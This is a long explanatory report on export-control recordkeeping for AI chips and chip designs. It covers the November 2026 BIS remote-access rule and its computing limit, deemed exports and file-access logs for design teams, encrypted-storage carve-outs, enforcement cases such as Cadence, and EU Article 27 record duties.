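BIS has left some doubt about whether the 12,000,000 limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. It describes the main control as covering computing supplied to "an entity" with the relevant headquarters, which suggests a separate limit for each customer. But it uses "companies" when describing a data center that changes its use after the export. Wiley's summary uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster's uses the plural.

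Many cases would depend on whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to unrelated customers combined. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 chips with a TPP of 16,000, each company's total is 8,000,000, which is below the limit. If the limit applies to their combined total of 16,000,000, the data center would need a license.

The limit could reasonably apply to each restricted customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS wants to prevent restricted companies from training advanced AI models, and two unrelated customers do not pool their chips to train one model, which favors a separate limit for each. But a combined limit would prevent a single developer from avoiding the rule by splitting its order among several companies. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to access at a data center or across linked data centers, which fits a combined total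 somewhat better. The firm also lists the limit and the way BIS adds up computing as important issues for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Until BIS settles the question, it is safer for an operator to count all its restricted customers together and also keep a separate total for each ultimate parent, so that it has the figures for either reading.

Data centers count as one if they are linked, meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. If an operator's two Malaysian sites each supply 8,000,000 TPP to restricted customers and its software moves jobs between them, the operator has exceeded the limit. Sites may not count as linked just because they have the same owner. An operator claiming that its sites are separate would need network diagrams and scheduling settings from the period in question, because current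 settings are weak evidence of how the sites ran earlier. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing for restricted customers from the rest.

The control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exception is hard to document. An allocation log may show that a Chinese retailer used 2,000 chips in June, but the retailer could have used them to rank products, train a language model, or both. The retailer's contract, a signed statement of use and technical evidence about its computing jobs would help, but a provider may have promised its customers not to inspect their work. A provider that keeps this promise has to rely more on the customer's word to claim the exception.

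The control still applies when a foreign company builds US chips into its own servers. The EAR's *de minimis* rule often exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US content by value, but Morrison Foerster explain that it is not available here when a party has knowledge of the restricted use. Someone reexporting foreign-built servers therefore needs to record which chips are inside them, rather than rely on a calculation of the US share of their value.

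#### Services that were already running

Data centers that were supplying restricted companies above the limit before the rule's publication must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, if they want to continue. The deadline falls about four weeks after the comment period closes, and a pending application would not be enough. BIS warns that those without a license may "face future export restrictions".

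Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of past deployments significant but contestable. One ground for contesting them is that BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions gave operators who had read them good reason to believe that renting out computing was lawful.

Another objection is that continuing a service may not involve any transaction for which BIS can require a license. The chips are already in the data center, so if the same customer keeps using them in the same way, nobody exports them and there is no obvious change in their use or user. On this view, BIS can deny the operator more chips, but it would have trouble treating the service itself as a violation. The threat of future restrictions fits this view, since BIS could carry it out without proving that the operator had broken any rule.

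BIS could argue that its existing rules already covered some deployments. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and Hogan Lovells describe the 2023 headquarters requirement as covering chips destined "to or for" a restricted company. If a Malaysian operator bought a cluster solely to fulfill a contract with a Shanghai developer, BIS could contend that the chips were "for" the developer from the start and that the export needed a license years ago. That argument is much weaker for chips that an operator rents by the hour to hundreds of customers.

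Ordinary business records would do much to show which description fits. A customer contract that came before the purchase order and specified the same number of chips would help BIS. An allocation log showing many customers on the same machines over several years would help the operator. Operators that apply to continue an existing service will tell BIS who has been using the chips, so some will want legal advice about their past conduct before they file, and they have only 90 days to get it.

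#### Reports on American companies in five countries

BIS also imposed a license requirement on advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the data center has no Chinese customers. It does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if someone makes the required reports.

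The exporter, reexporter or transferor must make the report, according to Morrison Foerster. If an American cloud company buys servers for a data center in Malaysia from the California server builder, the builder makes the report. It will need evidence from the buyer of where the ultimate parent is headquartered, and it should keep that evidence with the report. Local resellers that handle the servers may also have to make reports.

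Section 744.24 still applies to companies relieved of the five-country requirement. If the American company's Malaysian data center supplies Chinese customers above the limit, the company needs a license, as any other operator there would.

#### Records that BIS names and records that prove compliance

In its summary of the November rule, BIS names the reports on American companies and requires due diligence on customers, including their ownership, and license applications where the controls apply. BIS does not mention access logs, allocation logs or usage records in the summary. The rule amends Part 743 of the EAR, which contains special reporting requirements, and Part 762, which covers recordkeeping.

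An operator nevertheless has little hope of showing that it stayed below 12,000,000 TPP without records of:

- which customers could use which chips, and when;
- the TPP of those chips;
- the ultimate parent of each customer at the time;
- whether its sites shared workloads.

The operator does not need the content of customers' jobs to establish any of these, unless it relies on the recommender exception. It also does not need a record of every login. TPP measures the rate at which chips can work, so the number of chips a customer could use at once matters more than the number of logins. A customer who logs in 40 times to use the same eight chips still has access to only eight.

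An operator with no restricted customers can keep fewer records. Its customer register and ownership checks would support its claim to have none, without any figures for computing use, as long as they also cover resellers' customers. The detailed records matter most to operators that serve some restricted customers and rely on being below the limit.

### Approved data centers and the AI Diffusion Rule

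The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already tried another way of getting information from data centers. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the validated end-user program to data centers from 2 October 2024, so that those that agreed to provide the information would not need a license for each shipment.

Approved data centers send BIS an inventory every six months. It can reveal that a server is missing, but not how computing was divided among customers. The logging and monitoring plan that BIS requires from applicants comes closer to recording use. A data center that BIS approved on the basis of such a plan would find it hard to explain why it had no logs, even where no general rule requires them.

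The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, would have expanded this system worldwide. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added new controls on chips and on the weights of certain advanced AI models. It divided approved data center companies into national and universal validated end users. A universal validated end user could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing in any one country outside a group of close US allies. To prove that it was within this limit, the company would have needed an up-to-date inventory of all its chips worldwide, including those it had never imported under the program.

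BIS also expected cloud providers to ask any customer training a controlled model on their chips whether it intended to export the model, and to apply for a license if necessary. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the concern that a provider might aid and abet a violation if the customer exported the model. The provider would have kept the answer in the customer's file with its identity documents.

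Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet certain security requirements. Two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The November 2026 rule completed the rescission.

Several provisions survive the rescission. The 2024 validated end-user program came from a separate rule, so it should remain in place, without the later division into national and universal users. The 2023 headquarters requirement also continues. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept one license exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of a rule that brings certain foreign-made chips under US jurisdiction. The control on model weights is gone, which removes the main reason to ask customers whether they plan to export a model. The January 2026 policy, however, still requires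 providers that use H200s in China to control where the weights go.

Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the surviving exception lets private companies outside Country Group D:5 and Macau receive chips for development, production or storage without a license, as long as neither the company nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in those places. A manufacturer might use the exception to hold servers in a Taiwanese warehouse while it waits for parts. To show that the exception applied, the manufacturer would need proof of who owns it and an inventory log placing each server in the warehouse. A usage record showing that the servers were running a customer's jobs would suggest that the exception did not apply.

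The rule also created license exceptions that BIS has since removed, including one for small amounts of computing power. A company that relied on one of these exceptions before the rescission should keep the evidence that it qualified, because the five-year retention period still applies to that export.

### Warning signs in cloud customers

BIS relies heavily on what companies know or ought to suspect, and it publishes warning signs to help them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on 13 May 2025, besides its announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies about using Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. BIS also issued guidance that day on the diversion of US chips. One warning sign was a data center that could not show it had the power, cooling and space to run the chips it had ordered. BIS also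 urged exporters to find out whether a customer's parent company was in a restricted country.

A policy statement issued at the same time dealt directly with cloud providers. BIS warned that exporting chips might require a license if the exporter knew that a foreign provider would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The 2009 opinion had contained a similar exception for weapons work. The 2025 statement applied the idea to AI training, giving providers a reason to record what a customer said about the purpose of a large order.

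The 2026 measures shifted attention from a customer's purpose to its ownership. Under the May 2026 guidance and the November rule, a Chinese parent company matters even if the customer's work is entirely civilian, apart from the exception for recommender systems. A cloud provider should look closely at a new customer that will not name its owners, a small company that orders far more computing than its business could need, or a reseller that refuses to identify its customers. All of these can have innocent explanations, and none proves a violation.

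A provider's response to such a sign can matter as much as the sign itself. If the provider asks about ownership, gets a registry extract and an explanation, and notes why it was satisfied, it has evidence that it acted reasonably. If an employee flags the account and nobody follows up, the flag may become evidence that the provider was aware of a high probability of a violation. Avoiding written records, which some companies may think is safer, is a poor strategy because investigators can often reconstruct what the company knew from its emails and invoices, and the company will have nothing to show that it looked into the matter.

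### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicit power to control remote access itself. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS describes the 2018 act as authorizing the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

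The November 2026 rule has reduced the need for the bill but has not eliminated it. BIS can still require a license only when chips move or their use abroad changes. Neither happens when a data center in Virginia rents a thousand chips to a company in Shanghai, because the chips never leave the United States. If BIS had power over remote access, it could require a license for the service. It could also regulate long-running services in other countries without having to argue that continuing them counts as a transfer.

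The bill would give BIS the power to control remote access and leave the details to the agency, so cloud providers would not have to keep new logs as soon as it became law. But if BIS then made remote access a controlled activity, that would weaken the main argument for leaving login records out of Part 762, which is that a login two years after delivery has nothing to do with an export. Providers in the United States that have never exported a chip could then have to keep export records.

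## Logging access to chip designs and other controlled technical data

Opening a chip design can count as an export, so a chip company has to apply export law to its engineers' everyday work as well as its shipments.

Many files at a chip company are not controlled, and foreign engineers are allowed to see some of the controlled ones without a license. The company therefore has to sort its files before it can decide whose access matters.

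### Telling whether a file is controlled

The arms rules come first. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover the weapons and military equipment on the US Munitions List, along with the technical data needed to design, make, operate or repair them. Anything that only ITAR controls is outside the EAR. The layout of a chip designed specifically for a missile's guidance system is likely to be ITAR technical data. The layout of a commercial AI chip is not, even if an army buys the chip. A company that is unsure should ask the State Department for a ruling, because under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* a classification from BIS does not establish that an item falls under the EAR. (BIS amended this part of the EAR in November 2026; the details here come from the August text.)

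A file outside ITAR is subject to the EAR if it contains software or "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The EAR excludes published information, patents and the results of fundamental research. The main control-list entry for AI chip know-how is 3E001, which covers the technology "required" to develop or produce the chips. "Required" technology is only the information peculiarly responsible for the chip's controlled performance, such as the layout of the computing cores but not a drawing of the fan bracket.

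The table applies these tests to four files. The last two columns are for cases where neither the engineer nor the recipient is on a restricted-party list.

| File | Likely status | A Chinese engineer opens it in California | Someone sends it to Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout file for an advanced AI chip | EAR technology, entry 3E001 | Deemed export, but the AI chip controls require no license (June 2026 text) | License needed |
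| Factory recipe for gate-all-around transistors | EAR technology, entry 3E905 | Deemed export; license needed for a new hire | License needed |
| Public data sheet | Published, so outside the EAR | No export | No controlled export |
| Compiled driver, free for anyone to download | Usually published software, outside the EAR | No export | Usually no controlled export |

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. In its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), BIS created a separate control, entry 3E905, for the know-how a factory uses to make these transistors. The entry does not cover layout files or the know-how used to produce them, so a chip designer can often do its work without using 3E905 technology, though its manufacturer cannot.

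The data sheet is outside the EAR because the company published it. If the company sent the same document to a customer under a confidentiality agreement a month before the launch, that copy was unpublished and might have been controlled. A dated copy of the public web page would show when the data sheet became public.

A driver is the software that lets a computer run the chip. The software entries for AI chips cover programs made for developing or producing the chips, so they do not cover ordinary drivers. Drivers that contain strong encryption need a separate check, because posting such software for free does not always take it outside the EAR. Showing source code to a foreign national in the United States can be a deemed export, but providing the compiled program cannot.

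### When access becomes an export

Sending a file abroad is an export even if no one opens it. An engineer in California who emails an unencrypted chip layout to a colleague in Shanghai has exported it, as has one who carries the file out of the country on a laptop.

Inside the United States, an export under the EAR requires a "release", which is harder to spot in a log. BIS defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it with a foreign person. Permission to open a file is therefore not a release. Suppose a foreign engineer has access to a folder of 12,000 files and has opened 40 of them. The company has released only the technology in those 40 files to her, but it would struggle to prove that without a log of which files she opened.

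Access log entries do not exactly match releases of technical data. Backup software may open every file in a folder under an engineer's account without her seeing any of them. If a colleague shows her a layout on screen in a meeting, the log records the colleague's access but not the release to her. A conversation in the corridor can also release technical data, and it leaves no log entry.

Permissions still matter legally, because a person needs authorization to hand over passwords or keys if they know that an unauthorized release will result. The request for a permission and the reasons given for approving it can show what the company knew. An engineer who borrows a colleague's password to open a file is also responsible, because the EAR cover releases that people cause to themselves.

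The EAR and ITAR handle nationality differently. The EAR treat a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Under ITAR, every citizenship the person has held counts. Neither treats a US green-card holder as a foreign person.

#### An exclusion for AI chip technology

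BIS restricts AI chip designs when they leave the country, but it has been more lenient toward foreign engineers already in the United States. *Regional stability*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the license requirements for advanced chips and related technology as of June 2026. These requirements exclude deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. A Chinese citizen could therefore work on the layout of an advanced AI chip in California without a license under those controls, although other controls could still apply, for example to an engineer from Iran or to someone on the Entity List.

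The exclusion is a policy choice that BIS has kept under review. BIS asked for comments on deemed exports when it expanded the chip controls in October 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The November 2026 rule amended the same section of the EAR, so companies need to check the current wording and record which version they relied on.

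Under the exclusion, an engineer's location matters more than her nationality. If she opens the layout while visiting Shanghai, she receives it in China, and a license is required. The same may be true in Malaysia or Singapore under the November rule, because Morrison Foerster says the new five-country requirement covers related software and technology. A US chip design company with an office in Penang could use the exclusion for US-headquartered companies, but it would have to report the transfers. A log that records the account and the file but not the engineer's location could not show which rule applied.

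The gate-all-around recipe has a stricter rule. Companies need a license to release it to citizens or permanent residents of countries in Country Group D:5 or D:1, a list that BIS uses for national security controls and that includes China and Russia. They would not normally need one for an Indian engineer. BIS issued a general license, which companies can use without applying, for engineers from the restricted countries who were already employed on 6 September 2024. This license requires annual reporting, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *new export controls on advanced technologies*. A company using it needs a dated staff list as well as a file log, because an engineer's eligibility depends on the hiring date.

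### Encrypted storage

Companies often keep design files in another country, or with a cloud provider that has foreign staff. Both the EAR and ITAR allow this without a license if the encryption on the files meets certain conditions. Storing or sending such a file, or giving someone access to the encrypted version, is then not an export. The ITAR conditions, in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, are somewhat stricter.

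| Condition | EAR | ITAR | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Unclassified | Unclassified | The file's classification |
| Encryption from end to end | No third party has the means to decrypt | The same, and the intended recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone authorized | Key logs, list of key holders, recipient approvals |
| Strength | A US government standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with sound key management, or something equally effective | The same standard, or strength comparable to at least AES-128, a common cipher | Module certificates, dated settings |
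| Location | Not intentionally stored in Country Group D:5 | Not intentionally stored in or sent to a country ITAR proscribes, and not sent from one | Storage regions, backup and replication settings |

The condition about third parties is the easiest to miss. Many cloud services encrypt stored files but hold the keys so that they can scan the files for viruses or make them searchable. Because such a service can decrypt the files, the company cannot rely on the carve-out unless it encrypts them before uploading and keeps the keys from the provider.

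Data can count as encrypted "end to end" even if it is unencrypted inside the sender's security boundary and inside the recipient's, as long as each boundary lies within one country. A company network that spans California and Taiwan does not count as a single boundary, so a file that crosses it has to be encrypted on the way. A network diagram from the time of the transfer would show where the boundaries were.

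A company may choose a data center in Ireland, but the provider's backup system may copy the files to another country. The company has some protection because the rule uses the word "intentionally", and data passing through a country over the internet does not count as stored there. But if the company selected "any region" in its settings, it would find it harder to argue that storage in a restricted country was unintended. Encrypting a laptop also may not protect someone who takes it to Shanghai, since the owner knowingly keeps the file in China during the visit.

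Certificates for encryption modules expire, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the encryption standard, scheduled the last FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list in September 2026. A company that used an older module should keep proof of the certificate's status when it used the module.

Neither carve-out requires a company to keep these records. If the conditions are met, there is no export, so Part 762 arguably does not apply. The 2020 edition of Part 762's cross-references, reproduced by OMB.report, includes calculations of US content in foreign goods but not the encryption carve-out. Companies still have a practical reason to keep the records, because a company that sent thousands of design files abroad and cannot show how it encrypted them appears to have exported them.

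The carve-out also ends when someone decrypts the file. An encrypted layout may lawfully pass through a server that an engineer in Shanghai manages, but a colleague who sends her the key needs the same authorization as he would to send her the layout. Logs of access to decryption keys are therefore evidence of exports as well as of security.

### What must be kept, and for how long

The five-year retention period under Part 762 runs from the latest of the events described earlier. For a file, the starting event is a transmission or a release, and there may be thousands of them. A company can keep all records of an engineer's access until five years after the authorization or the access ends, whichever is later. This is simpler than setting a separate deletion date for each time a file is opened.

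The catch-all item in Part 762 fits a log of access to controlled design files much better than it fits cloud logins, because each entry in the file log records the release itself. This holds even when the release needed no license, since a deemed export is still an export. But Part 762 does not require chip designers to turn on file logging.

ITAR's retention rules apply to companies that must register with the State Department, which include manufacturers and exporters of military items. They keep records of technical data, licenses and exports under exemptions for five years. The period runs from the date the license or other approval expires or, for an exemption, from the transaction. Anyone using an exemption must also record details that the EAR do not generally ask for:

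- a description of the technical data, and its stated end use;
- the recipient's name and address;
- the person responsible for the transaction;
- the date and the method of transmission.

A file-transfer log could supply the date and method. It would rarely contain the end use or the name of the person who decided that the exemption applied, so someone has to write those down.

Stony Brook University tells its researchers to keep export records under both systems for five years from the last activity or the expiration date. These records include internal assessments of whether a license was needed and negotiations about exports that never took place. Using one rule for both systems is a sensible simplification for a small compliance office. The assessment is the document most likely to go missing when the answer was "no license required", because no application follows.

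One EAR provision explicitly requires personnel records. It applies to foreign companies that lawfully hold US technology and want to share it with employees from third countries, which would otherwise be a "deemed reexport". One way to qualify is to screen each employee for substantive contacts with Country Group D:5, obtain a nondisclosure agreement and maintain a technology security plan. The company must keep the screening records for five years or as long as the employee works there, whichever is longer, and give them to BIS on request.

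Such a plan, which US companies usually call a technology control plan, lists the controlled files, the people who may see them, and the locks, passwords and training that keep others out. The EAR do not require every US company to have one, but a license to employ a foreign engineer may include it as a condition. The company would then find it hard to meet that condition without keeping the logs it promised in the plan.

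### Where the law asks for audit logs

The Defense Department requires contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information, including export-controlled data, to follow a NIST security standard called SP 800-171. Under the standard, they must create and retain system audit logs in enough detail to investigate unauthorized activity. They must also be able to trace actions to individual users, synchronize their system clocks and protect the logs from tampering.

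The second revision of the standard requires contractors to keep logs for as long as they need them for monitoring and investigation, so each contractor must choose and justify its own retention period. A separate contract clause requires a contractor that reports a cyber incident to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Neither period replaces the five years required under export law. A contractor with one year of logs could satisfy a security assessor but have no logs to show BIS for a release that happened three years ago.

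These duties come with defense contracts. SP 800-171 does not bind a company that designs AI chips only for commercial customers, though the company may adopt it voluntarily. Its file logs then serve only as evidence, which can help the company if they are accurate but cause it problems if they have gaps. ITAR does not generally prescribe system audit logs either, so a company that handles ITAR technical data without a defense contract is in much the same position.

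### A foreign engineer joins the design team

Suppose a California chip design company hires an engineer to work on the layout of an advanced AI chip, starting on 1 March 2027. She is a Chinese citizen with an H-1B work visa. The team's server has one folder for layouts and another for process documents from the factory, some of which describe how to make gate-all-around transistors. If the deemed-export exclusion still applies, she can use the layout folder without a license, but she needs one to use the process documents about those transistors.

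The company's assessment begins before she arrives, because the employer must certify in the H-1B petition whether it needs an export license to release technology to her. To answer honestly, the company has to know her citizenship and what is in the folders, and it should check her name against the restricted-party lists. A common mistake is to classify the whole project at once. If the company labels everything "AI chip design", it will conclude that it needs no license and miss the factory recipe. Another mistake is to demand citizenship papers as part of the form that proves her right to work. The Justice Department has penalized employers for this, because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship.

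Next someone gives her access. The record should list the folder, the approver, the legal basis and an end date. Managers often ask for "the same access as" an existing team member. If that colleague is a US citizen who can open the process documents, she will be able to open them too, without anyone having decided that she should.

Once an engineer has access to controlled design files, the file server logs what she opens. A useful entry contains her account, the exact file and version, the time, the device and its location, and whether she viewed, copied or printed the file. Tracing access to a person is harder in chip design because much of the work consists of large automated jobs that read thousands of files overnight, often under a shared account. The log will show that "layout-service" opened a file at 2:14 a.m., but identifying who submitted the job requires the job scheduler's records.

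With controlled technical data, the most likely violation is access that the system allows, but security staff usually search logs for refused attempts, which are signs of an intruder. For example, a colleague might mistakenly save a process recipe in a layout folder that an engineer has permission to open. The engineer could then open the recipe without knowing what it is, even though her approval doesn't cover it. A reviewer would catch this only by checking new files for controlled content and comparing the files she opened with those she is approved to see.

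If she becomes a permanent resident in 2028, she stops being a foreign person, and her later openings of layouts are no longer deemed exports. The company needs the date to tell which openings in the log were deemed exports. Opening a layout during a visit to Shanghai would still be an export to China, whether she went before or after that date. The company should block access from abroad or have her ask for permission before she travels.

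She leaves on 30 April 2029. The company should disable her account that day, revoke her keys and recover her laptop, which may still contain design files. The usual mistake is to close the main account but overlook her login to the factory's document site, which the factory controls. It is also a mistake to delete her account so completely that the logs show only an identification number that nobody can match to a name. If the authorization or access ends that day, the company should keep the assessment, the approval and the logs until at least 30 April 2034.

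### Two enforcement cases

Intevac, a California maker of equipment for producing hard disks, made a mistake similar to the one in this example. In 2014 it agreed to pay $115,000 to settle BIS charges that it had released controlled drawings and production technology to a Russian employee without a license. BIS alleged that the releases continued after the company realized it needed a license and applied for one. The company applied to correct the problem, but the application became evidence that it knew a license was required. An engineer's access has to stop on the day someone concludes that a license is necessary, and the log should show that it did.

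A much larger case involved Cadence Design Systems, which sells ready-made chip designs and the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million to the Justice Department and BIS. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold design tools and technology to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. The university bought them under an alias, Central South CAD Center.

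Neither classifying the files correctly nor keeping an access log would have been enough to prevent this. A party on the Entity List generally needs a license for anything subject to the EAR, whatever its classification, and a log could have recorded every download accurately but shown only the alias. According to prosecutors, the subsidiary's head of sales had told colleagues in an email to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Such an email is also a record that Part 762 requires companies to keep.

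## Keeping export records under European Union and United Kingdom law

Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the EU's main law on exporting dual-use items, requires exporters to keep a register of their exports. A company that sends controlled chip designs abroad without recording the export therefore breaches the Regulation. The general rule in Part 762 of the EAR is narrower and covers only records that a company happens to make or obtain. The Regulation applies directly in every member state, but national authorities grant the licenses and national law sets many of the details. Great Britain uses an older version of the law, with a shorter retention period.

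### Which chips and designs the lists cover

An exporter needs a license to send anything listed in Annex I of the Regulation out of the EU. The Commission usually updates this list once a year to match what governments have agreed in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods.

AI processors are a recent addition to the EU control list. *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gave field programmable logic devices, which buyers can reconfigure after manufacture, as its example of advanced computing circuits. In September 2026 the Commission announced wider coverage. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the additions include some advanced computing circuits and electronic assemblies, including chips with one or more digital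 processing units. *Check your material master*, by the export-control software company AEB, places the new circuits in entry 3A501 and dates the change to 20 November 2026, one day after the US rule on remote access took effect.

The entry covers only some of these chips, so an exporter has to compare each model's data sheet with the entry's wording. A US classification under 3A090 does not determine the European one. The exporter also has to date the comparison, because a model that left Rotterdam without a license on 19 November may have needed one the next day.

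A listed chip remains controlled inside a server if it is the server's principal element and someone could feasibly remove it. Exporters judge whether it is the principal element by the quantity, value and know-how involved, and the processors in an AI server will usually meet the test. The list covers both new and used goods.

The EU controls technology "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, even if the same technology could also be used for an unlisted product. Exceptions include information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

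#### National lists and unlisted items

Member states may control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes three countries' lists. Finland's covers high-performance chips, such as graphics processors and Google-style tensor processors, along with related computers and technology. The Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment, and Spain's includes both chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. Unless an entry provides otherwise, these lists apply to exports to every destination outside the EU.

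National lists cover items that Annex I leaves out, so the Finnish entry suggests that the common list still omitted many AI processors in July 2026. Since November, the Finnish entry has probably mattered most for chips outside the new EU wording. It can also affect exporters outside Finland. For example, a German company exporting a chip found only on the Finnish list needs a license if the German authority informs it that the chip may be for a use that threatens public security or human rights. The company should keep the notice and its date because the notice creates the license requirement.

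Other rules cover unlisted items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify its national authority. In some countries, grounds for suspicion are enough to require a license. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) names fifteen member states with that rule, including Italy and Sweden, and Belgium has it in part. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Poland do not have it. A Swedish exporter therefore has a stronger reason than a Dutch one to record how it resolved doubts about a customer.

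Article 27 is less clear about whether the register must include unlisted items. It requires records of exports of "dual-use items", which the Regulation defines broadly as items with both civil and military uses, but its paragraph on transfers inside the EU covers only items listed in Annex I. Read literally, the broader wording would require companies to register nearly every computer they sell abroad. National law and practice determine how far the duty extends. Including unlisted processors adds little work for a chip exporter, which will have the invoices anyway.

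### What Article 27 requires

The duty depends on what a company does with the item:

| Activity | What the records must show | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Export from the EU | Description and quantity of the items; names and addresses of exporter and consignee; end use and end user, where known | Five years |
| Brokering or technical assistance | Description of the items; period of the service; destination; countries concerned | Five years |
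| Transfer of an Annex I item to another member state | No list of contents | Three years |

Each period runs from the end of the calendar year in which the export, service or transfer took place. Records of exports on 2 January and 30 December 2026 must therefore be kept until the same date, 31 December 2031. This is easier to program into a deletion schedule than the American rule, under which a known reexport or the end of a contract can restart the five years. A European company that reexports US chips may have to follow both rules and keep its records until the later date.

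The periods are minimums. Dutch tax law, for example, generally requires companies to keep their business records for seven years, so a Dutch exporter will keep its invoices for longer than Article 27 requires. It may not keep its file-server logs long enough, unless somebody has identified them as export records.

For a physical shipment, ordinary commercial papers are usually enough. An invoice for 64 processors of a named model gives the description and the quantity. It need not give serial numbers, so an investigator who found one of the processors in Shenzhen might be unable to match it to the sale. The exporter has to record details of the end user only "where known", but it will usually know them, because an applicant for an individual license must give complete information about the end user and end use, normally with a signed end-use statement.

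Unlike BIS in Part 762, the European Parliament and Council did not specify a file format or set conditions for replacing originals with copies, so a company has to look to national law for those rules. It must also be able to produce the records when its national authority requests them.

#### Brokers and technical assistance

Suppose a trader in Rotterdam arranges the sale of AI servers from a warehouse in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia. The trader is a broker even though the servers never enter the EU. It needs a license only if its authority has told it that the servers may be for one of the weapons or military uses described above, and it must notify the authority if it learns of such a use itself. Article 27 does not limit the record duty to licensed deals, so the trader seems to need records of this sale even if it needs no license.

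Those records need not name the customer, but if the deal required a brokering license, the license would have to identify the end user and its exact location. A company that only transports, finances or insures the goods, or provides general advertising for them, is not a broker. The Netherlands has extended its brokering controls to unlisted items, while Germany and Poland have not.

Technical assistance includes repairs, training, advice and sharing working knowledge, in person or by telephone or video. An engineer who travels from Eindhoven to set up a cluster in Malaysia provides it, and so does one who trains a visitor from Malaysia in Eindhoven. As with brokering, the license requirement depends on whether the assistance is linked to weapons or military uses. It does not apply to the minimum help needed to install, operate, maintain or repair equipment that already has an export license.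 Article 27 contains no such exemption from recordkeeping, so a careful company logs this help too.

### When sharing a file is an export

Under the Regulation, sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU is an export, and so is "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people or companies outside the EU. The exporter is whoever decides to send the file or make it available, and may be a company whose server is in another country.

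The table applies this to a controlled chip layout belonging to a company in Eindhoven.

| What happens | Is it an export from the EU? |
|---|---|
| An engineer emails the layout to a colleague in Singapore | Yes |
| An administrator gives the Singapore team permission to open a folder in Amsterdam | Yes, on the natural reading, even before anyone opens it |
| An engineer describes the controlled details to Singapore by telephone | Yes |
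| A Dutch employee opens the layout while visiting Singapore | Very likely |
| A Chinese citizen living in Eindhoven opens it at the office | No |
| Backup software copies it to a server in the United States | Probably, though national guidance may differ |

European law departs most from American practice in the second case. Inside the United States, giving someone permission to open a folder is not a release under the EAR, but under the EU wording, giving that permission to someone abroad can itself be the export. The words about making technology available would add very little if the export occurred only when someone opened the file, since a download is already an electronic transmission, though that narrower reading is arguable.

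A company therefore needs to keep a record of who could open which folder, from which country and between which dates. A log of opened files is still useful, especially after a mistake, when the company wants to show that nobody used the access. But an empty log would not prove that there was no export.

The European definition is also narrower in one respect, because the Regulation has no deemed exports. Whether access counts as an export depends on where the recipient is, so the nationality of the engineer living in Eindhoven does not by itself make her office login an export, though sanctions or national law may still restrict what the company can show her. Here too, the log needs to record the location of each login.

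#### Files in the cloud

The European Parliament and Council wanted to reduce the burden on exporters by using general or global licenses, or "harmonised interpretations", for certain transmissions, including cloud storage. This passage is in the preamble and creates no exemption. But it suggests that they thought an upload could be an export, since otherwise there would be no burden to reduce.

The Regulation's articles contain no exclusions for encrypted files like those in American law. A company that encrypts a layout before storing it in Virginia, and keeps the only key in Eindhoven, has a good argument that it has made no usable technology available to anyone in the United States. Its argument is weaker under the separate wording on transmission to a destination outside the EU, because the encrypted file was sent to one.

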